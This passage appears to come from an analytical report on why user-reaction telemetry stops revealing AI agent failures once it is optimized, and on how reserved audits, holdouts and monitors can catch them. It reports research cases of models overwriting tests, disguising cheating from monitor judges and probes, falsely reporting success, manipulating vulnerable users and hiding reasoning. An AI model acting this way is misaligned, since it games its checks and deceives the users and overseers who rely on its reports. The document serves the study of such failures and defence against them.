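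Targeted behaviour is easy to miss in an average. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, 20 of them from vulnerable users, and a model gives harmful answers to 10% of the prompts. If training then makes its answers to all 20 of those users harmful and changes nothing else, the overall rate of harmful answers rises to at most 12%. Two random samples of 1,000 prompts could differ that much by chance. If the benchmark includes no vulnerable users, the rate doesn't change.

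User reactions average out in the same way. In the opening example, suppose the optimized agent's failure rate rises from 20% to 70% for 2% of its users. The overall failure rate rises by one percentage point, but the rejection rate rises only from 12% to 12.1%. If those users like what the agent does to them, the rejection rate could fall.

A company could test its chatbot separately on vulnerable users, but it would have to know which differences between users matter, including some that hardly anyone would think to test. In one experiment, Williams and colleagues made half of the simulated users vulnerable and gave the chatbot no clue to who was vulnerable except each user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned to behave harmfully towards users who liked red and properly towards those who liked blue.

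Benchmark scores can also improve when a fix doesn't work. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, where it made up as much as 75% of the total in some runs. This improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice in therapy conversations.

Checking conversations like those used in training worked better, though the researchers' AI judge often missed subtler steering, as in the booking conversations. Outside testers would struggle to run this check because they usually don't have a company's user conversations.

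### Which failures stay visible

Users are most likely to notice a failure that appears quickly, gets in their way and is hard to explain away. If a program won't start, the developer usually finds out when she runs it. She is less likely to notice a security hole, a missing requirement or a wrong assumption about how her company works.

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested a coding agent on tasks in business management software. Wrong field names and badly formatted data caused error messages, but poor business decisions usually didn't, and the agent almost always reported success. In one case, it invented a rule that damaged LED boards must be stored in a fridge and wrote working code based on it. Checking only whether the code ran would not have revealed the mistake.

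Task completion reveals even less about failure. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5 submitted a solution in all 250 of its runs on a software repair benchmark, but only 44% of the solutions passed the project's tests. Checking for unfinished tasks would have caught none of the 140 failures.

Runs in which the agent repeated itself or took many steps were somewhat more likely to fail, but the correlation between length and success was only −0.26. Comparing several models wouldn't have exposed every failure either, because they tended to fail on the same easily misread tasks, and no model solved eight of them.

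The remaining failures can become less visible even if the agent never learns to hide them. Suppose the original 200 failures consist of 120 obvious ones, which users always reject, and 80 subtle ones, which they always accept. Training on rejections removes 80 of the obvious failures and leaves all the subtle ones. The agent now fails at 120 tasks instead of 200, but recall, the share of failures that users reject, has fallen from 60% to 33%.

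The rejection rate would fall to 12.8%. A company that assumed users' reactions hadn't changed would calculate a failure rate of 5.6%, less than half the true rate of 12%. It would correctly conclude that the agent had improved, but would overestimate the improvement.

### When a hack becomes a bug report

Jackson and colleagues argue that each attempted hack becomes a bug report, which gives more reason to hope that an optimized signal can still reveal failures. A product with millions of sessions can reveal problems that no tester thought of.

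The argument holds if the hack causes harm that users can see, and if their reactions reach the company in a form it can recognize. Suppose an agent has a million sessions a day, users reject 12% of them, and a hack spoils 100 that they would otherwise have accepted. Even if users reject all 100, daily rejections rise only from 120,000 to 120,100, and chance alone can change that total by several hundred from one day to the next. The company would be much more likely to find the hack if it read the complaints and saw that 100 people had said the agent deleted their tests.

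The argument can also hold when users don't see the harm, as long as the hack changes another quantity the company monitors. Composer's falling editing rate is an example, but Cursor noticed the fall only because it was already counting edits. If an agent made the same number of edits but left out the difficult parts of each request without telling the user, the editing rate might not change.

Cursor doesn't explain how it discovered Composer's other hack, the broken tool calls. Neither case shows that user complaints exposed the problem, so they provide little evidence that users will find the flaws in a company's reward.

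Fixing only the hacks that users or monitoring detect can also make a later absence of reports misleading. Suppose training produces ten hacks and six are detected. The company fixes those six, the reports stop, and four hacks remain. If further training produces ten more and the company again detects and fixes six, eight remain. Each time, the lack of complaints looks like evidence that the agent has no hacks left, even though the number of hidden hacks has grown.

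## How can telemetry be kept useful for finding failures?

To find failures that users don't report, a company needs evidence that it hasn't used to shape the agent. A reserved signal is a measurement that the company keeps out of training, release decisions and targets so that it can serve as this evidence. It can come from ordinary telemetry or from separate checks of some of the agent's work.

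### Why holding back some reactions isn't enough

If a company trains an agent on 90% of its users' reactions and reserves the other 10%, the reserved reactions would show whether the agent had only learned the quirks of particular users, but not whether it had learned to oversell its work, because a false summary fools users in both groups.

A second AI judge can have the same weakness. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on programming problems whose tests it could overwrite. A larger model judged each answer, and the small model lost reward whenever the judge flagged cheating. In three training runs, the judge's accuracy on cheating fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. The margins of error are wide, and stronger judges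 might have lost less accuracy, but keeping a similar judge in reserve offers limited protection.

The model had learned to make cheating look legitimate. For example, 29% of its cheating answers included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% when no monitor was in use.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random, which left the model no pattern to exploit. At 70% or 90% accuracy, the simulated monitors worked as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A reserved signal should therefore make different mistakes from the reward, even if it makes more of them. If the reward depends on what users think of the agent's summary, running the code is a better check than asking another model to read the same summary.

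Some developers also keep the reasoning that a model writes before it answers for monitoring rather than training. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the technique they use to see how the model reached it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its graders don't see the model's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that, all else equal, developers should prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice". It treats monitoring this reasoning as one layer of protection among several, since a model can cause some harms without complex reasoning.

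### Auditing accepted sessions

The most direct check is for the company to pick accepted sessions at random and have reviewers or new tests establish whether the work was right. In the earlier example, where the rejection rate fell to 12%, either 18% or 2% of the accepted results were faulty. A random sample of 50 accepted results would contain about nine faulty ones at the higher rate and about one at the lower rate.

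A precise estimate takes more sessions. To measure a failure rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the company needs

*n* = 1.96² · *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Estimating a rate of 18% with a margin of error of 3 percentage points takes about 630 sessions. The number is almost the same whether the agent handles a hundred thousand sessions a month or a hundred million.

If the company only wants to know whether failures have become more common, it can compare two periods. The number of sessions it needs from each is

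*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from an 18% failure rate takes about 290 sessions per period. If each session takes half an hour to review, reviewing them all takes 145 hours.

Reviewers' mistakes increase the number of sessions the company needs to review. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of faulty results and wrongly flag 5% of good ones. Failure rates of 10% and 18% would appear as 12.5% and 18.5%. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 6, so the company needs about 570 sessions per period instead of 290. Reviewers who see only what the user saw will also miss many of the faults the user missed, so they need the agent's commands and their output, and enough time to check them.

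An audit of accepted work alone doesn't show how many failures users caught. If the company also audits rejected sessions, it can recalculate the shares of failures and successes that users reject. It can then use those shares to correct the rejection rate, instead of figures from before the agent changed.

Random audits often miss rare failures. If the agent deletes important data in one accepted session out of 10,000, a sample of 630 has only a 6% chance of including a case. A failure that affects 2% of users is also easy to miss, since only about 13 of the 630 sessions would come from them. The company can review a larger share of sessions that come from small groups or involve risky actions, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling, but it still can't audit customers who don't let it read their sessions.

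### Keeping an earlier agent in use

Online services often keep a long-running holdout group, which *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) describes as users who never receive new features. A company could similarly keep 1% of its users, chosen at random, on an earlier version of its agent.

Comparing the current agent with a frozen one helps separate changes in the agent from changes in its users. Suppose the current agent's rejection rate falls from 20% to 12%. If the frozen agent's rate falls just as much, the cause is probably something other than the agent, perhaps employers setting acceptance targets. If the frozen agent's rate stays at 20%, the drop comes from changes to the current agent. Those changes may have made it better or only more convincing, so the company should have sessions from both groups audited by reviewers who don't know which agent did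 the work.

A holdout can also test the effect of removing part of a system. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), Facebook gave a random group of users a version of its feed ranking with fewer measures of quality. A company could likewise maintain an agent trained without user reactions, to see what training on them improves and what it damages.

The comparison should run long enough for users to adjust. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment, with about 300,000 users in each group, in which a page announcing an app's new features significantly reduced page views in the first week. The effect was no longer significant by the end of the third week. People may also need weeks to learn when an agent's confident summaries are wrong.

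*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) reports that the search team at the Chinese app WeChat ran only two long-term experiments on single changes during the period studied, partly because of the cost. In a long comparison of agents, much of the burden falls on the users kept on the old version. If 10,000 people each assign 20 tasks a month to a frozen agent that completes 80% of them, and the new one would complete 85%, they finish 10,000 fewer tasks a month than they would with the new agent.

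Most holdouts also run for a long time without teaching companies anything, according to *SQR* (2018), which recommends starting one only with a clear objective. For an agent, a suitable objective would be to find out whether accepted work contains more hidden faults than it did six months ago.

The frozen agent becomes a worse comparison over time. Programming libraries change, so it may start failing for reasons unrelated to the new agent's training. It may also have had some of the flaws the company is looking for from the start.

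The two groups can also affect each other. A developer with the frozen agent may spend her day repairing code written by a colleague's newer agent. *Network Experiments* analyses a similar problem for features that link two users. If a tenth of users are in the holdout, the others can use the feature with only about 90% of their contacts, which makes its measured effect smaller. Assigning everyone on a team to the same agent would reduce this problem, but the company would need more users to get the same precision.

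### Measures that move when the target is gamed

Composer's habit of asking questions showed up in its editing rate. An agent can reduce rejections by avoiding edits, but its editing rate then falls. A company can look for a similar second measure to track alongside each signal it optimizes.

| Target | How an agent can game it | Companion measure |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Make only easy suggestions | Accepted suggestions per opening |
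| Few rejected edits | Ask instead of editing | Edits and questions per task |
| Success rate on valid attempts | Break tool calls on hard tasks | Share of tasks excluded from the data |
| Hearts | End conversations early | Farewells and follow-up questions |
| Merge rate | Submit only the easy parts | Share of requests completed in full |

Most of these measures take little work because the product already records the necessary events. The last one is harder, since someone has to decide what the user asked for.

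In A/B testing, a guardrail is a metric that a new version must not make worse. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) describes a common rule for releasing a change, which requires at least one success metric to improve significantly and every guardrail to pass a non-inferiority test. Passing this test rules out a decline larger than a set margin.

Testing many metrics normally raises the risk that one improves by luck, so companies require stronger evidence for each. Under this rule, only the success metrics need that correction, because a bad version that passes one guardrail by luck must still pass all the other tests before release. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, the significance threshold is 5% divided by two, or 2.5%, instead of 5% divided by twelve.

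But guardrails can block good versions. If a harmless version has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has only about a 60% chance of passing them all. A company might respond by allowing wider margins. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends also testing each guardrail for deterioration, to protect against margins that are too wide. If the company tolerates a fall of two percentage points in the editing rate, and a large test shows a fall of almost exactly one, the version passes the non-inferiority test, but the deterioration test still detects the decline.

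These rules protect against chance, but only partly against gaming. A companion measure can reveal a hack only if someone has already thought of the hack, or at least of something it would disturb. If the company also rewards the editing rate, the agent could keep that rate up with trivial edits.

### Waiting for later outcomes

Later outcomes, such as bug reports, reversed changes and security incidents, can reveal faults that nobody could see when the user accepted the work. Measuring for longer can also overturn an early result. *Evaluating for the long term* describes how YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than a holdout group.

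According to the same source, when a social network changes how it ranks content, the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a two-week test would show less than 30% of the final effect.

The delay is a serious problem for agents that change quickly. If a company updates its agent every five hours, a bug report that arrives 90 days later concerns a version about 430 updates old. A later failure is also hard to connect to one session, because other people may have changed the code since. But a company comparing two agents doesn't need to trace every failure if it assigned users or teams at random, because it can compare how many bugs each group reports.

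Later outcomes are better suited to evaluation than to training. Han and colleagues found that long-term signals such as return visits can be much harder to predict from a model's responses than heart reactions are. A company therefore loses little useful training data by reserving them for evaluation. It should still choose them carefully, because users also return to an agent that flatters them.

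### How a reserved signal leaks

Using a signal to choose which version to release also optimizes against that signal, though usually less than training on it does. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) illustrates the difference with developers who have many ideas for training an AI system, only 10% of which produce an aligned one, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned system needs only a small change to pass.

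MacDermott expects most misaligned systems to learn to pass the test if the developers penalize failing it during training. A pass would then leave the chance that a system is aligned at about 10%.

If developers instead save the test for the end and discard every system that fails, then out of 100 systems, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass. A system that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. But developers have to train five or six systems, on average, to get one that passes.

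Even here, the test is no longer strictly a reserved signal, because the company uses it to decide what to release. Once a system has passed, the test provides no further information about it, and the nine misaligned systems are the ones whose faults it misses.

MacDermott concedes that developers usually look at earlier scores to decide what to try next, rather than picking new ideas at random, so they can end up fitting their choices to the test. He says this is much less of a problem in practice than training on the test.

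The effect can still be large. Suppose a company keeps adjusting its reward until an audit of 290 sessions shows a failure rate of 14% or less. If a version's true rate is 18%, it has about a 3% chance of passing by luck. After 20 such versions, each with its own audit, there is roughly an even chance that at least one has passed and the company thinks it has solved the problem.

Auditing the winner again with fresh sessions would correct this, because the luck is unlikely to repeat. It wouldn't help if the reviewers have a blind spot, such as trusting well-commented code. Each adjustment that improves the score may then make the agent slightly better at exploiting that blind spot, and the same reviewers would make the same mistake on new sessions.

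OpenAI used to evaluate its models for problems such as deception mostly to track progress, but it has since promised to let those problems block a launch. The promise seems justified after the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI now needs other measurements that don't decide releases. Otherwise, it may select for models whose deception its tests can't detect.

Signals can also leak into training by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed models' reasoning to the training signal. One error went unnoticed for a long time and affected both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Separately, Anthropic exposed Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it hadn't decided whether to avoid training on it.

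Training can change a signal even if that signal never enters the reward. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that training only on a model's outputs can make its reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. Also, because the answer follows from the reasoning, innocent-looking reasoning can make a well-rewarded answer more likely, so training reinforces both.

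Companies therefore need to record every use of a reserved signal, including informal uses. They can limit how often a team sees the audit results during development, and use different reviewers for the final check. As a simple example, *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses one judge for training and three different monitors for evaluation, and keeps the training data separate from the test problems.

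### Limiting or constraining the reward

A company can also try to make its reward harder to game by adding distance penalties, reweighting users, or, as Meta did in its moderate version, giving user reactions less weight.

Lowering a signal's weight removes only the hacks that reduce other parts of the reward by enough to outweigh the remaining gain. Suppose the reward is 0.7 times a helpfulness score plus *w* times a hearts score, and an early farewell loses 1 point of helpfulness but gains 5 points for hearts. The farewell increases the total reward if 5*w* is greater than 0.7, so it does at a weight of 0.3 but not at 0.1. A farewell that doesn't lower the helpfulness score increases the total reward at any weight above zero.

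This could be one reason farewells became more common even in the moderate version. Another may be that Meta paired each reward with its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward may have had little direct influence on the conversations used to train for hearts.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer is helpful enough, which would make helpfulness a constraint instead of a term in a sum. The table shows three possible replies with made-up scores.

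| Reply | Helpfulness | Hearts | Weighted sum (0.7 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 5.0 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Warm answer | 4.8 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Early goodbye | 2.0 | 12 | 5.0 |

The goodbye has the higher sum because enough hearts can make up for any loss of helpfulness. If the company instead requires a helpfulness score of at least 4.5, the warm answer ranks first. Han and colleagues expect such a rule to allow farewells when a user is ready to leave, but prevent the chatbot from repeating them.

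They haven't tested this minimum helpfulness score, and it has weaknesses. Helpfulness above the minimum adds nothing to the reward, so training would favour a reply that scored 4.5 for helpfulness and 3.1 for hearts over the warm answer. A fixed minimum may also be too strict for hard questions and too lax for easy ones. Comparing each reply with the original model's answer to the same prompt would probably work better. But the constraint still depends on the accuracy of the model that scores helpfulness, and training would reward the agent for exploiting that model's mistakes, so the company would need another way to measure helpfulness.

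Wong and colleagues found that the difficulty of the training tasks also affects how often a model learns to cheat. Without a monitor, their model learned to overwrite the tests in every run on a hard set of problems, but in only 60% of runs on an easier set. A model has less to gain from cheating if it can often earn the reward honestly. A company can control difficulty more easily in simulated training than in live use, where users choose the tasks.

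### Adding safety data and filtering the training data

Williams and colleagues tested two other remedies on chatbots trained with simulated user reactions. One was to add good and bad examples, made from two public safety datasets, to every round of training. Even large amounts of this data did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy conversations, probably because harmful encouragement still earned the best reactions there, so training continued to reinforce it.

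The other remedy was to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. One version of the filter rated harm on a five-point scale, and another used rejected conversations as negative examples. Each had benefits, but these didn't seem to combine.

The filter rejected a large share of conversations in most settings. Even in the therapy and political conversations, where it caught the most harm, the chatbots could still learn to be consistently harmful from the borderline cases that passed. Those cases had also earned some of the best reactions, so they may have pushed the chatbots towards behaviour that users rewarded and the filter only just allowed. In the booking conversations, filtering out lies led the assistant to distract users instead.

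A company that detects bad behaviour can discard the example or penalize it. Discarding gives the agent less information about the detector, but also less reason to stop behaving badly. Wong and colleagues compared the two approaches using probes, detectors that read a model's internal activity. Penalizing flagged answers taught the model to change that activity to avoid detection. Discarding them did not, but the model still found kinds of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Discarding brought no benefit when language models were the judges.

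Light penalties didn't stop the cheating. With a double-weight penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into almost entirely wrong answers, because avoiding the probe mattered more than solving the problem. Discarding examples can also let an agent avoid a penalty if it can cause the discard, as Composer's broken tool calls showed.

A detector used in training is also a poor way to evaluate the result. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites earlier evidence that penalizing what a monitor detects can remove visible signs of bad behaviour faster than the behaviour itself.

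### What reserving a signal costs

Every signal that a company withholds from training could have improved the agent. Wong and colleagues, for example, trained a medical chatbot with a reward that sometimes favoured agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. After they improved their monitors and made the training questions easier, this sycophancy fell to about the level of a model trained without the flawed reward, with little or no loss of accuracy. If they had kept the monitors out of training, the monitors would have revealed the sycophancy without reducing it.

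*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, sets out the trade-off with Bayes' rule. After a system passes a test, the odds that it is aligned are

odds after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned systems / pass rate of misaligned systems)

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a system is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and the ratio of pass rates is 9, so a system that passes has even odds of being aligned. If training on the test makes every system pass, the ratio falls to 1 and the test becomes useless. If the training also raises the share of aligned systems from 10% to 60%, the company is still better off than if it had reserved the test, although it can no longer tell which systems are aligned. If the share rises only to 30%, the company would have done better to reserve the test.

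The company usually can't know these numbers in advance. The reply suggests using good tests on trial runs to learn which training methods work before the main run. It also points out that a reserved test is less useful to a company that can't afford to discard the systems that fail it, which would be 82% of them in MacDermott's example.

Companies lose much more by holding some user signals out of training than others. If Alibaba's Qwen Team had held out all its users' follow-up messages, it would have lost the coding improvements that came from training on them. An audit of 630 sessions would add very little to such a large set of conversations, but it could show whether the work users accepted from the model had become less reliable. I would therefore train on the plentiful reactions and keep the audits and later outcomes for finding failures.

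Keeping audited sessions out of training is hardest when an audit uncovers a serious fault, because the company then has a good reason to train on what it found. It can instead collect new examples of the same fault and train on those. But the agent may learn to avoid only the form of the fault that reviewers recognize, so the next audit would need reviewers or tests that look for it in a different way.
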